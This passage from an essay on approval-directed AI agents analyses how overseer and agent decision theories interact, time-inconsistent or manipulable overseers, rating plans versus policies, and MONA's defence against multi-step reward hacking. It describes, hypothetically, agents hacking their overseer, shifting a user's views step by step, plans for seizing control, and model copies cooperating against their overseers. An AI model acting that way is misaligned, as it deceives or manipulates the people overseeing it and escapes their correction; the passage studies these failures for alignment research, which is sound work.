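The sum runs over everything Hugh might know or observe. Since the action gives Hugh no information beyond what he gets from the observation, E[U(H) | do(a), o, e] and E[U(H) | a, o, e] both equal E[U(H) | o, e]. Arthur can therefore replace do(a) with *a*, and the law of total expectation reduces the sum to E[U(H) | a], which is what EDT maximises, even though Hugh's formula was causal. This holds even if Hugh doesn't see the full outcome, as long as the action adds nothing to what he has seen.

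If Hugh sees only the action, there is no *o*, and the sum becomes:

E[R | a] = Σ P(e | a) × E[U(H) | do(a), e]

This time the do(a) stays. Hugh's private information doesn't depend on what Arthur does, so P(e | a) equals P(e | do(a)), and the sum reduces to E[U(H) | do(a)]. Arthur reasons evidentially but maximises the same quantity as a CDT agent.

If Arthur follows CDT, the first case works the same way with the roles reversed. In the second case, the only link between the action and the reward is that the action causes the reward, so E[R | do(a)] equals E[R | a]. CDT and EDT then give the same answer about how to get a good rating, and only Hugh's formula matters.

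### An overseer who sometimes looks

Oesterheld calls these cases extremes and expects a real overseer to learn something from both the action and the world. To see what can happen in between, suppose Hugh counts the money with probability *q* and otherwise rates the action alone. Arthur doesn't know which he will do. The expected advantage of taking one box is then:

- Arthur follows CDT, Hugh uses EDT: 799,000 × (1 − q) − 1,000 × q
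- Arthur follows EDT, Hugh uses CDT: 799,000 × q − 1,000 × (1 − q)

In the first combination, Arthur takes one box unless Hugh counts the money more than 99.875% of the time. In the second, Arthur takes one box if Hugh counts it more than 0.125% of the time, so a Hugh who wanted him to take both boxes could lose control of the choice by counting it just 1% of the time. EDT determines Arthur's choice at almost every value of *q* because the options differ by 799,000 under EDT and by only 1,000 under CDT. With other payoffs, CDT could determine the choice more often.

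MONA combines the two kinds of rating by design, with one reward for immediate results and another for expected long-term effects. Oesterheld concludes that if an overseer uses both, the designer has to align both the overseer's decision theory and the agent's. That means choosing a decision theory for the agent, which approval direction was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Does approval direction leave decision theory open?

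Oesterheld's second case supports Christiano's claim that the designer doesn't have to settle on a decision theory. If Hugh rates only Arthur's actions, he can remain undecided between CDT and EDT, or change his mind, and Arthur's own decision theory won't override Hugh's judgment. Oesterheld acknowledges that the 2014 Arbital essay stated this result without proof.

His condition is that Hugh gives his ratings before making any new observations of the world. But the same essay allows the hypothetical Hugh "the benefit of hindsight", and its bridge example relies on Hugh knowing more than Arthur. This extra knowledge can mean that Hugh no longer determines which decision theory Arthur follows.

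Hugh can lose control of Arthur's choice even if he gives his rating before Arthur acts. Suppose he secretly looks inside the opaque box beforehand and then uses the causal formula. If the box is full, he will give 1,000,000 for taking it alone and 1,001,000 for taking both. If it is empty, he will give 0 and 1,000. An Arthur that follows EDT and wants the highest earned rating reasons that if it takes one box, Hugh has probably seen a million dollars. It therefore takes one box, although Hugh always rates taking both higher. To stay in control, Hugh has to avoid seeing anything correlated with Arthur's choice, including things that happened long before it.

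Looking in the box has a different effect with hypothetical or forecast ratings, where Arthur compares Hugh's ratings of both actions using the same beliefs about what Hugh has seen. Once Hugh knows what is in the box, he rates taking both 1,000 higher even if he believes in EDT, because the choice gives him no further evidence about the contents. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where EDT recommends taking both for this reason. Letting Hugh look before he rates would therefore make Arthur take both boxes whichever theory Hugh holds, even though nobody had decided that he should.

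Hugh's ratings are less accurate if he doesn't look at the results of Arthur's actions, which Oesterheld notes may slow Arthur's learning. Suppose Hugh believes the predictor is right 90% of the time, but it is no better than a coin flip. One-boxing then yields 500,000 on average and two-boxing yields 501,000. If Hugh never sees any results, he will keep rating one-boxing at 900,000.

The better Hugh's foresight, the less he loses. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the overseer's approval equals the value the best policy would go on to obtain, an agent that looks only one step ahead still behaves optimally. They call this an "existence proof" because it shows that good enough approval would work, but not that anyone can provide it. The theorem covers ordinary decision problems, where outcomes depend on the agent's actions and not on someone's prediction of its policy.

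Hugh can recover some accuracy by studying the results of earlier decisions, as long as he rates each new decision before its result comes in. He then has to decide what he can infer from those results about an action that Arthur hasn't taken yet.

### Where the overseer's "what if" comes from

According to MacDermott and colleagues, EDT and CDT need different kinds of data. For EDT, it is enough to record what similar agents do when they face the same problem and what they get. CDT requires an experiment that assigns actions at random, from far enough outside the situation that the predictor couldn't have foreseen the assignment.

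If Hugh relies on records of past choices, he will see that agents who took one box usually became rich. If he then rates each action by its average payoff in those records, he is using the evidential formula, even if he doesn't know about EDT. To estimate the causal formula from data, he would have to override some agents' choices after the predictor had made its forecasts. The million would then be there equally often for agents made to take one box and agents made to take both, and the second group would average 1,000 more. The same applies to an automated overseer that learns from records.

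Two overseers who use the causal formula can still disagree. Suppose Arthur plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Hugh has to imagine Arthur cooperating. He could imagine changing only this Arthur's move. Defecting is then worth one point more whatever the copy does. Or he could imagine changing the output of the program they share, so that both make the same move. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting is worth 0.

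MacDermott and colleagues call these physical and logical notions of causation. They describe functional decision theory (FDT) as a form of CDT in which the agent uses the logical notion and chooses a decision rule instead of a single action.

Oesterheld's model leaves out purely logical links between copies, because standard causal graphs can't represent them. He suggests adding a node for the output of the shared program, as a common cause of both moves, and says his results would carry over. But the extended theorem would still only establish when Hugh's notion of causation is the one that matters, not which notion he should use. Hugh could settle this question about logical counterfactuals by common sense when Arthur was choosing between two banknotes, but common sense is less help here.

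The theorem also assumes that Hugh knows everything Arthur knows and that Arthur already has a model of the world, including how Hugh rates actions. A learned model of Hugh might contain its own decision theory. In a comment on Arbital's essay on act-based agents, Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, that a system predicting a person might conclude that he approves of whatever maximises expected utility, using notions of utility and counterfactuals that aren't quite his. The system could then do something irreversible by following the theory it had learned. Rating actions wouldn't be enough to prevent this, since Arthur would be following its mistaken version of Hugh's theory.

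### Agents that learn from their rewards

Oesterheld's proof covers a single decision by an agent known to follow CDT or EDT. He left open whether it extends to sequences of decisions and which theory, if any, describes the learning programs people actually use.

Bell, Oesterheld and colleagues answered part of the second question. In their version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to the program's policy, value-based learners can settle only on taking both boxes. But they note that in most versions the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy. A learner then faces an ordinary problem in which one action pays more on average, and with the standard figures it would learn to take one box. The same program can therefore appear to follow CDT in one version and EDT in the other, so a designer can't necessarily identify "the agent's decision theory" from its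 code.

Rating only actions can simplify the learner's problem. Suppose that in Bell and colleagues' version Hugh sees only the choice, assumes that Arthur makes the same choice every time, and always rates taking one box 10 and taking both 5. The reward for each choice no longer depends on Arthur's policy, so an ordinary learner settles on one box. Oesterheld's second case thus extends to such a learner, provided Hugh doesn't revise his ratings as Arthur's behaviour changes.

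*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment in training Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by rewarding outcomes in stories with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above. In one story, the same model runs two market vendors, and each vendor decides whether to hold its price or cut it.

The researchers sampled 16 responses at a time and graded each by the average points its choice would earn against the other 15. Training reinforced responses that scored above the group's average. Suppose eight responses cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator meets seven other cooperators and eight defectors and averages about −0.07 points, while each defector averages about 1.07. The group average is 0.5, so training reinforces defection, even though a group that always cooperated would average 1 point and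 a group that always defected would average 0.

After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. It also answered 130 multiple-choice questions about its attitudes to decision theory. After training, 24 answers had switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two had switched the other way. So training on outcomes changed the model's answers about decision theory in the abstract as well as how it played the game.

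If a Hugh who follows evidential decision theory had instead rated each choice separately, knowing that the other player was a copy, he would have given cooperating a 1 and defecting a 0. The same training method would then have favoured cooperation.

The researchers made the environment as simple as they could so that the effect would be easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on such exact copies of the prisoner's dilemma, and that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more general settings with many agents. Further training might also easily reverse the effect.

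### When the overseer is a language model

These leanings matter more if a language model fills Hugh's role, since its idea of "what would happen if" then determines the ratings. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to measure how models reason about such problems. The current version, DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers and the 130 about attitudes, which have none. One question with a correct answer, reproduced in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), asks whether Alice should buy and wear a sleep mask before she plays Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The mask could help if she would take both boxes on seeing the million, because without it the predictor would foresee that choice and leave the box empty.

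The best models now make few mistakes on such questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 questions right, and Epoch AI puts the score for random guessing at 40%. But knowing what each theory recommends doesn't determine which one a model will use when it rates an action.

The attitude results suggest that many models favour something other than plain CDT or EDT. The Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which decision theory is correct, and both preferred FDT every time. An informal test from early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, put Newcomb's problem to seven leading models, and all seven took one box. It also posed a case where smoking is harmless but a gene causes both smoking and cancer. CDT and FDT recommend smoking if you enjoy it,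 while a simple form of EDT recommends against it because smoking is a sign of the gene. Six models chose to smoke, and the seventh declined to give a personal answer. One-boxing and smoking together fit FDT best, but the author asked only a few times and found that the models' stated confidence changed with the wording.

The test also replaced the million with $1,001. Two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to taking both boxes. The author suggests that models that switch weren't reasoning from principle, but EDT recommends switching unless the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate. At 99% accuracy, one box is worth about $991 and both are worth about $1,010. Grok 4 calculated about the same two figures as DeepSeek and still took one box. A designer therefore can't infer a model's ratings from the theory it says it prefers, and would have to test the ratings directly, varying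 the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

If one model serves as both Arthur and Hugh, their decision theories may agree, as Oesterheld requires, but the system would then follow whatever theory the model picked up in training, which may not be one anyone chose. Copies of the model may also treat their own choices as evidence about each other's. MacDermott and colleagues warn that some safety proposals rely on AI systems policing one another, and that systems with certain decision theories could cooperate against the people overseeing them. A designer might prefer a model that follows CDT for this policing, although the same model would defect against its copies in cases where people wanted them to work together.

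## Do approved steps add up to an approved plan?

Most useful projects take many steps, and Arthur chooses each step by how highly Hugh, the overseer, would rate it. Christiano needed those steps to produce overall behaviour that Hugh would approve of, especially when they were steps in Arthur's own reasoning. He wanted Arthur to perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, not because it served some goal of Arthur's. In the 2014 Arbital essay, he claimed that "if Hugh is coherent", steps that Hugh rates highly lead to overall behaviour he would approve of, just as steps that maximise some quantity X lead to behaviour that maximises X.

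Christiano saw an advantage in building Arthur this way. Hugh may rate some actions highly only because he misunderstands them, and an Arthur that searched for the highest rating might find those actions. If Hugh also has to approve of how Arthur searches, Arthur has no reason to look for Hugh's mistakes. But in the discussion that followed the essay, Christiano said his largest concern with the scheme was that approved behaviour built from approved steps might be more brittle than goal-directed behaviour built from goal-directed steps.

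### What does "coherent" have to mean?

Christiano didn't define the word. For his claim to hold, Hugh must at least judge every step by the same standard and correctly forecast how Arthur will continue. If U is how good Hugh thinks a whole course of events would be, his rating of action *a* at step *t* is then:

V_t(a) = E[U | Arthur does a at step t, then continues as it really will]

Suppose the project has a last step. When Arthur gets there, the action with the highest rating is the best one by Hugh's standard. One step earlier, Hugh knows what Arthur would do after each action, so he gives the highest rating to the action that leads to the best result overall. The same reasoning works back to the beginning, so Arthur follows the best plan available.

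The argument fails if Hugh wrongly forecasts what Arthur will do next. Suppose taking a pump apart is worth −3 and then fitting a new part is worth 10. (Hugh could rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1.) If Hugh expects Arthur to finish, he rates taking the pump apart at 7. If he expects Arthur to stop halfway, he rates it at −3, so Arthur never starts the repair.

### Costs that weigh more when they are due

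Suppose an audit costs 6 and returns 10 one step later, and Hugh halves every amount that isn't immediate, however far off it is. His rating of the audit depends on when Arthur asks:

- one step in advance: −6/2 + 10/2 = +2
- when the audit is due: −6 + 10/2 = −1

Hugh approves of the audit in advance and rejects it when the time comes, although he has learned nothing new.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, analysed this pattern in a person who plans how to spread a fixed amount of spending over time and may revise the plan later. He showed that the person will always keep to the original plan only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that an amount *t* steps away has weight k^t. If Hugh discounted by 20% per step, he would rate the audit at −4.8 + 6.4 = 1.6 in advance and −6 + 8 = 2 when it was due. He would approve it both times,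 because the return comes one step after the cost and so always has 80% of the cost's weight.

Strotz distinguished this from caring about a particular date. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason doesn't grow stronger as the day approaches. Hugh can therefore care more about some dates than others without contradicting himself. But people often give extra weight to whatever is close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites psychological research suggesting that people and other animals often prefer a large, late reward to a small, early one until the small one is close, and then switch.

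### Harms too small to notice

Now suppose Arthur shortens a machine's safety check by a few seconds each day. Each cut saves 1 but causes 2 worth of extra wear that Hugh doesn't notice, so he rates it +1 when it is really worth −1. After a hundred approved cuts, their true total is −100. Small steps made it harder for Arthur to hack Hugh, but here they make the problem worse because smaller harms are easier to miss.

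Hugh would stop this if he knew about the wear. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a harder case in which the person knows everything relevant. A "self-torturer" wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each move seems worth making. At setting 1,000 he has ten million dollars and is in excruciating pain, and he would rather be at 0 with no money. He knows this throughout, because he can compare all the settings each week before deciding.

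If Hugh had to rate all 1,001 settings at once, he couldn't express these preferences as numbers, because they run in a loop. But if he compares only two neighbouring settings each week, his ratings from different weeks can be inconsistent. A seller could exploit a similar loop in a buyer's preferences. In the encyclopedia's example, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. After three trades, he has the computer he started with and three dollars less.

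Approved steps can also add up to a bad plan when Hugh can't rank the options. The philosopher John Broome illustrates this with the story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and they aren't equally good either. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain, and may reasonably turn back when he reaches it. But setting out and turning back is worse than never leaving, because it damages Isaac's trust in him. If Hugh answered "either is fine" at both points, he would allow Arthur to do the same.

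### An overseer whom earlier steps have changed

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose standards depend on what an AI system has already done to them. In one example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates being shown them at −100, but if he becomes a conspiracy theorist he will rate it at +100. If a system that adds up Bob's ratings as they arrive shows him the theories, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one. Over three or more steps, it gets the highest total by converting him.

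Approval direction does better here. Arthur considers only the rating of its current step, so the −100 stops it at the start. This doesn't help if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, because Arthur would then keep him that way. It also doesn't help if the change is so gradual that Bob approves of every step.

For example, suppose Hugh's political views lie on a scale from 0 to 10. He gives his highest rating to articles 1 point more extreme than his own views, and reading one moves his views to match it. If he starts at 0, Arthur can move him to 10 with ten articles. Hugh approved of each article when he rated it, but at the start he would have rejected any article beyond 1.

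A single step can do similar damage if Hugh doesn't foresee its consequences. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that gets a high rating today for showing clickbait. The clickbait leaves the user disillusioned with the system's recommendations, so later ratings fall. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses the clickbait, while one that plans further may avoid it. Hugh can lower today's rating to account for the later harm, as overseers are meant to do under MONA, but only if he foresees his own disillusionment.

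Letting the original Hugh judge every step can trap him in his earlier views, as Carroll and colleagues show. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist at the start and later recovered, a system that followed his original ratings would try to convert him back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that assistants that hold closely to what their users used to want fit the world less and less well as it changes.

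*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes letting a person's preferences change, but limiting how far a system may move them from where they would have been under some reference policy. It sets one limit for each step and another for the total. A limit of 1 point per step would permit all ten articles, so a limit on the total is also needed. Someone must also decide which reference policy is appropriate, and *Constructive Alignment* accepts that this depends on culture and on the person's stage of development.

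### A promise that has already paid off

In a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a man stranded in the desert. The driver will take him to town only if the man will pay on arrival, and the driver can tell whether he means to. Once they reach town, the man has nothing to gain by paying. If he acts only for future gain, the driver sees this and leaves him in the desert.

Arthur could face the same problem with a supplier who will deliver a part worth 10 if he predicts that Arthur will pay him 2 afterwards. The whole plan is worth 8. But once the part has arrived, paying is worth −2 and not paying is worth 0, so Hugh will disapprove of paying if he looks only at consequences. The supplier foresees this and doesn't deliver, so Arthur gets nothing.

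Hugh uses the same standard throughout and correctly forecasts that Arthur won't pay, so he has made neither of the mistakes that the definition of "coherent" rules out. The argument that worked back from the last step fails because it relied on results depending only on what Arthur does, and here they also depend on what someone predicts Arthur will do. Christiano's claim therefore also requires that nobody treats Arthur differently because of a prediction about its later steps.

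The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to pick it from a list of whole plans, and "rationally implementable" if the agent could rationally take each step when the time came. If Hugh looks only at consequences, the plan that includes paying the supplier after delivery is choosable but not implementable.

In practice Hugh would often approve of paying, because he values honesty or because other suppliers would hear if Arthur didn't pay. His approval can also depend on his decision theory. Functional decision theory favours the rule "pay after delivery", which is worth 8. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend not paying once Arthur has the part, just as both recommend taking both boxes when Newcomb's boxes are transparent.

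### Naive and sophisticated overseers

Strotz described what can happen to someone who will later abandon his own plans. If he doesn't realise this, he keeps making plans and breaking them, and typically becomes a spendthrift. If he does realise it, he can restrict his future choices in advance or choose the best plan among those he will actually carry out. Economists now call the first person "naive" and the second "sophisticated".

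The difference shows up if Arthur has to book the audit one step in advance, for a fee of 1. A naive Hugh expects to go through with the audit, so he rates booking at −1 + 2 = 1, and Arthur books. When the audit is due, Hugh prefers to cancel, so Arthur cancels. Hugh approved every step Arthur took, but he has paid 1 for an audit that didn't happen.

A sophisticated Hugh knows he will cancel, so he rates booking at −1 and Arthur doesn't book. This saves the fee, but Hugh loses an audit he thought worth having.

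He could instead approve of a contract with a cancellation penalty of 2. When the audit was due, cancelling would be worth −2 and going ahead −1, so he would go ahead. Strotz opens his paper with the passage in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus has his crew tie him up and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Hugh could similarly approve of Arthur ignoring his later ratings, but then Hugh couldn't correct Arthur after changing his own mind for a good reason.

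Foresight can also keep the self-torturer from going all the way to 1,000. Suppose he gets no more offers once he refuses one, and that he would accept a total rise of fewer than 150 settings but refuse a rise of 150 or more. From any setting above 850, he would carry on to 1,000. At 850 he would refuse, because carrying on would mean a rise of 150. Knowing that he would stop at 850, he would also refuse at 700, and by the same reasoning at 550, 400, 250 and 100. If he starts at 0, he therefore stops at 100. This is much better than 1,000, but where he stops depends oddly on the length of the dial. If the settings went up to 1,050, he would refuse the first step.

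This is difficult for Hugh. What Arthur does tomorrow depends on what Hugh approves of tomorrow, so Hugh has to predict his own later ratings to forecast Arthur's behaviour. Those ratings depend on what Hugh will then expect to approve of the day after. Arthur has to predict the whole chain, including any mistakes Hugh makes in it.

If Arthur knows Hugh better than Hugh knows himself, it may book the audit even when certain that Hugh will cancel it, because a naive Hugh rates booking highly and Arthur goes by his rating. A warning to Hugh would solve this, but Arthur gives one only if it expects him to rate the warning above booking straight away.

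If a project has no last step, Hugh can't work backwards from the end. Suppose he approves of saving money today only if he expects to approve of it every day from now on. Then "I will keep saving" and "I will give up" can each be a correct forecast, much as Arthur had two consistent predictions about hacking.

Planning a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an agent can stay where it is for a steady reward or leave for a one-time reward. The best plan over any fixed period longer than one step is to stay until the last step and then leave. If the agent replans at every step, the last step is always still ahead, so the agent always intends to leave and never does. In this case, never leaving is fortunate because staying yields more reward in the long run.

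*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how much foresight a person needs to steer a system that learns from his behaviour. The person decides sensibly whether to start something, but how long he continues depends on impulse. For example, someone at work wants a music service to play calm music, but he listens for longer when it plays a singer he finds distracting. The service tries to maximise his listening time. If he would listen to ten songs by the singer or four calm ones, calm music is the better choice for the service only if he accepts the singer less than 40% of the time.

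When he refuses, he gets nothing, though he would have enjoyed the singer somewhat. Shirali proved that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can steer the system towards what they want, while the others end up serving its objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, can greatly shorten the horizon. Arthur isn't trying to maximise listening time, but a Hugh with similar impulses would still have to think about what his ratings teach Arthur as well as whether he likes the present step.

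### Which failures come from rating by steps?

A human assistant who asked Hugh for instructions every morning would also book the audit and then cancel it. Hugh gives too much weight to the present, and this affects anyone who treats his latest instruction as final. Rating by steps still contributes to the problem, because Hugh judges the audit again just when its drawbacks seem greatest to him. An agent that adopted his earlier judgement as its goal would carry out the audit.

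The unnoticed wear on the machine is also mainly a problem with Hugh's judgment, and it would mislead any adviser who relied on his opinion. Showing him all hundred cuts together might help, since a total of 200 in damage is easier to see than 2 from a single cut. The self-torturer's trouble comes more from the steps themselves. He already knows what the high settings feel like, and goes wrong only because he never has to choose between them and setting 0.

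Any adviser could raise the problem of a changing overseer, because teachers, doctors and friends all change the people they help. Asking Hugh about a whole plan wouldn't settle whether to rely on his judgment from before or after he changes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even for times when she is tired. The numbers in her case are exactly the same as in Bob's, so anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the other system should leave Bob alone needs a reason beyond the ratings.

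They compared eight objectives for an AI system whose users' preferences change, and found that each either encouraged objectionable influence or was too cautious. One cautious objective lets the system act only if every possible version of the person would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. In both Bob's case and Diana's, that leaves doing nothing as the only option.

The failure with the supplier can happen even if Hugh has no fault except caring only about consequences. It comes from deciding afresh at each step, so a goal-directed agent that followed causal decision theory would also lose the part.

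A goal-directed agent has the advantage that its goal stays the same from one step to the next, so it judges every step by one standard without any effort from its designer. This supports Christiano's suspicion that approval is more brittle than goal-direction. Arthur judges each step by whatever standard Hugh has at the time. Christiano intended this and called it "a feature, not a bug", because he hoped that overseers would grow wiser while their underlying values stayed the same. If Hugh discovers that the audit is useless, he ought to be able to cancel it. But his ratings could also go from +2 to −1 if he merely balked at the cost, and Arthur would have to know why they changed to tell the two cases apart.

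## Does rating plans or policies restore consistency?

Hugh, the overseer, approved of the audit in advance and cancelled it when it was due. Nothing required his second rating to be consistent with his first. The smallest remedy is for him to record each plan he approves, with his reasons, and rate later steps as parts of that plan.

Suppose Hugh subtracts 2 from the rating of any departure from a plan unless he has learned something new. When the audit is due, going ahead is still worth −1, but cancelling is now worth −2, so the audit happens. This works like the contract with a cancellation penalty, except that Hugh can drop the deduction if he discovers that the audit is useless. He then has to tell a real discovery from an excuse, and Arthur, the agent, has to predict Hugh's judgment. A deduction of 2 is also too small to ensure that the supplier is paid after delivery, because paying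 costs 2 as well, which leaves Hugh indifferent.

A record can also include running totals of small harms, such as the cuts to the safety check. The self-torturer can write down that he will stop at setting 15 and treat a move to 16 as a breach. But if ten articles have moved Hugh's views from 0 to 10, a record only shows him how far they have moved, and he may be pleased with the change.

### Whole plans

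Hugh could instead rate complete plans and leave Arthur to carry out the best one without asking again. Because Hugh rates each plan only once, no later rating can conflict with the first. He rates the audit at +2, and it happens. He rates the plan that includes paying the supplier at 8, and the supplier delivers if the supplier can tell that Arthur will stick to the plan.

In exchange, Hugh loses the ability to change his mind while the plan is running, an ability Christiano considered a strength of the design. A clause that lets Hugh stop the plan would restore that ability, but stopping is itself a step, and he would judge it by whatever standard he had at the time.

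Whole plans are also harder to judge, and Hugh's judgements of them are harder to predict. With ten actions available at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and Hugh would have to imagine each one to its end. If Arthur's estimates of what each step adds to the rating have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error for the whole plan has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Arthur also picks from a much larger set, which makes it more likely to choose a plan it has overrated.

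Christiano relied on small actions partly because they can't contain a whole plan for seizing control. He acknowledged that rating plans brings this danger back, but thought it would be easier to handle because people can watch a plan unfold and take other precautions. In the earlier example with forecast ratings, a single attempt to hack Hugh with a 10% chance of success never looked better than doing nothing. A plan with 20 independent attempts succeeds about 88% of the time. Under the same ratings, that plan looks better than doing nothing once Arthur thinks its own chance of adopting the plan is above 19%. Hypothetical ratings would exclude the altered Hugh's judgment, but the real Hugh would have to spot the hacking attempts among the plan's other steps.

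### A rule for every situation

A fixed plan can't respond to surprises, so Hugh might rate policies instead. A policy says what to do in every situation, such as "pay if the part arrives, and otherwise don't". With two actions, there are 1,024 policies for ten possible situations and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Most of these situations will never arise, but Hugh has to consider them all, because a policy can behave well everywhere except in one rare case.

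Rating policies can give a different answer from rating actions even when nobody is predicting what Arthur will do. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a man drives home past two exits that look the same. Taking the first is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one. A program that restarts from the same state before every decision would have this problem too, so we can treat Arthur as the driver.

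Arthur has to follow the same rule at both exits. Always leaving yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so if these are the only policies, Hugh prefers always continuing. But suppose Hugh instead rates the action when Arthur reaches an exit, expecting Arthur to follow the policy of always continuing. He thinks the two exits are equally likely, so he rates leaving at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 and continuing at 1. If Arthur follows these ratings, it leaves at the first exit and gets 0. Hugh's preference reversed even though the payoffs were the same and he learned nothing that should have changed his mind.

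Arthur can do better by randomising. If it continues with probability *p*, the policy is worth:

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. To rate single actions under this policy, Hugh has to decide how likely Arthur is to be at each exit. Every trip reaches the first exit and two in three reach the second, so he might give them probabilities of 60% and 40%:

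- continuing = 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6
- leaving = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Hugh then has no objection to the best policy, but Arthur can't work out from equal ratings that it should continue two times in three. If Arthur breaks ties by continuing, its payoff is only 1.

Hugh could also weigh the exits differently. One trip in three reaches only the first exit, and on the others Arthur is equally likely to be at either exit, so the chance that he is at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Continuing is then worth about 1.67 and leaving about 1.33, so Hugh would tell Arthur to abandon the best policy. Philosophers call the first method "thirding" and the second "halfing", after the answers these methods give to a similar puzzle.

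### Could the agent be inside a prediction?

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in problems like the driver's, CDT accepts the best policy if the agent uses thirding. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a similar result holds when other people predict the agent. They build on the idea that an agent facing Newcomb's problem might be a simulation run by the predictor to forecast its choice. If the agent thinks this is 50% likely, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put in the million and a 50% chance of costing the agent 1,000, so CDT rates one-boxing 499,500 higher than two-boxing.

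The same reasoning would make Hugh approve of paying the supplier. If there is a 50% chance that Arthur is only in the supplier's imagination, paying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 more than not paying. Hugh could therefore rate one action at a time and still get the result of the best policy, as long as he held this odd belief.

Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs of this kind exist whenever the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly enough with the agent's policy, even if nobody runs a literal simulation. CDT then allows the best policy, though it may allow others too. If the predictor's behaviour can jump, no reasonable theory of such beliefs works in some cases.

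If Hugh uses the causal formula to rate a whole policy, the result depends on when he imagines Arthur choosing it. Suppose Newcomb's predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. Cooper and colleagues note that CDT then recommends taking both boxes from any point of view after the birth. Similarly, if Hugh follows CDT and the supplier has already formed his opinion of Arthur, Hugh rates the policy of not paying above the policy of paying.

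### How much of a policy counts as evidence?

If Hugh follows EDT, he has a different choice to make, which is whether to update his beliefs on the next action alone or on the entire policy. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) identifies these as two natural ways to extend EDT to embedded agents that act repeatedly and observe something after each action. Such an agent's model of the world includes probabilities for its own later actions. A hidden state, such as the supplier's opinion of Arthur, may be linked to those actions and also affect what the agent observes.

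Suppose Arthur has to pay a fee of 2 to order the part, and the supplier's forecasts of whether Arthur will pay on delivery are 90% accurate. Based on its model of itself, Arthur thinks there is a 50% chance that it will pay. In fact it won't, because paying will be worth −2 by then.

- If Arthur updates only on placing the order, it expects delivery with a probability of 50%, so ordering is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.
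- If it updates on its whole policy, it treats its later refusal to pay as evidence about the supplier's forecast. Delivery then has a probability of 10%, and ordering is worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1.

Arthur places the order in the first case and not in the second. CDT has only one natural extension, because an action the agent sets, now or later, gives it no evidence about the hidden state. Under CDT, the chance of delivery is 50% either way, so Arthur orders.

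Everitt and colleagues keep their agents consistent over time by giving them a fixed lifetime and working back from its end. They also require each agent's model to assign every action a positive probability, which avoids the undefined values that came up in the five-and-ten problem.

### Short steps with far-sighted ratings

MONA goes in the other direction. It keeps the steps small and relies on the overseer's ratings for foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if high rewards follow it at any later point. MONA counts only the rewards for the present step:

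- ordinary reinforcement learning: r(now) + r(next step) + r(the step after) + …
- MONA: r_I(now) + r_A(now)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's rating of the action's long-term usefulness, which he gives without seeing the results.

MONA targets "multi-step reward hacking", in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward for something the designers didn't want, and no single step would have been enough. Farquhar and colleagues proved that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control only the states and rewards of its present step, not later ones.

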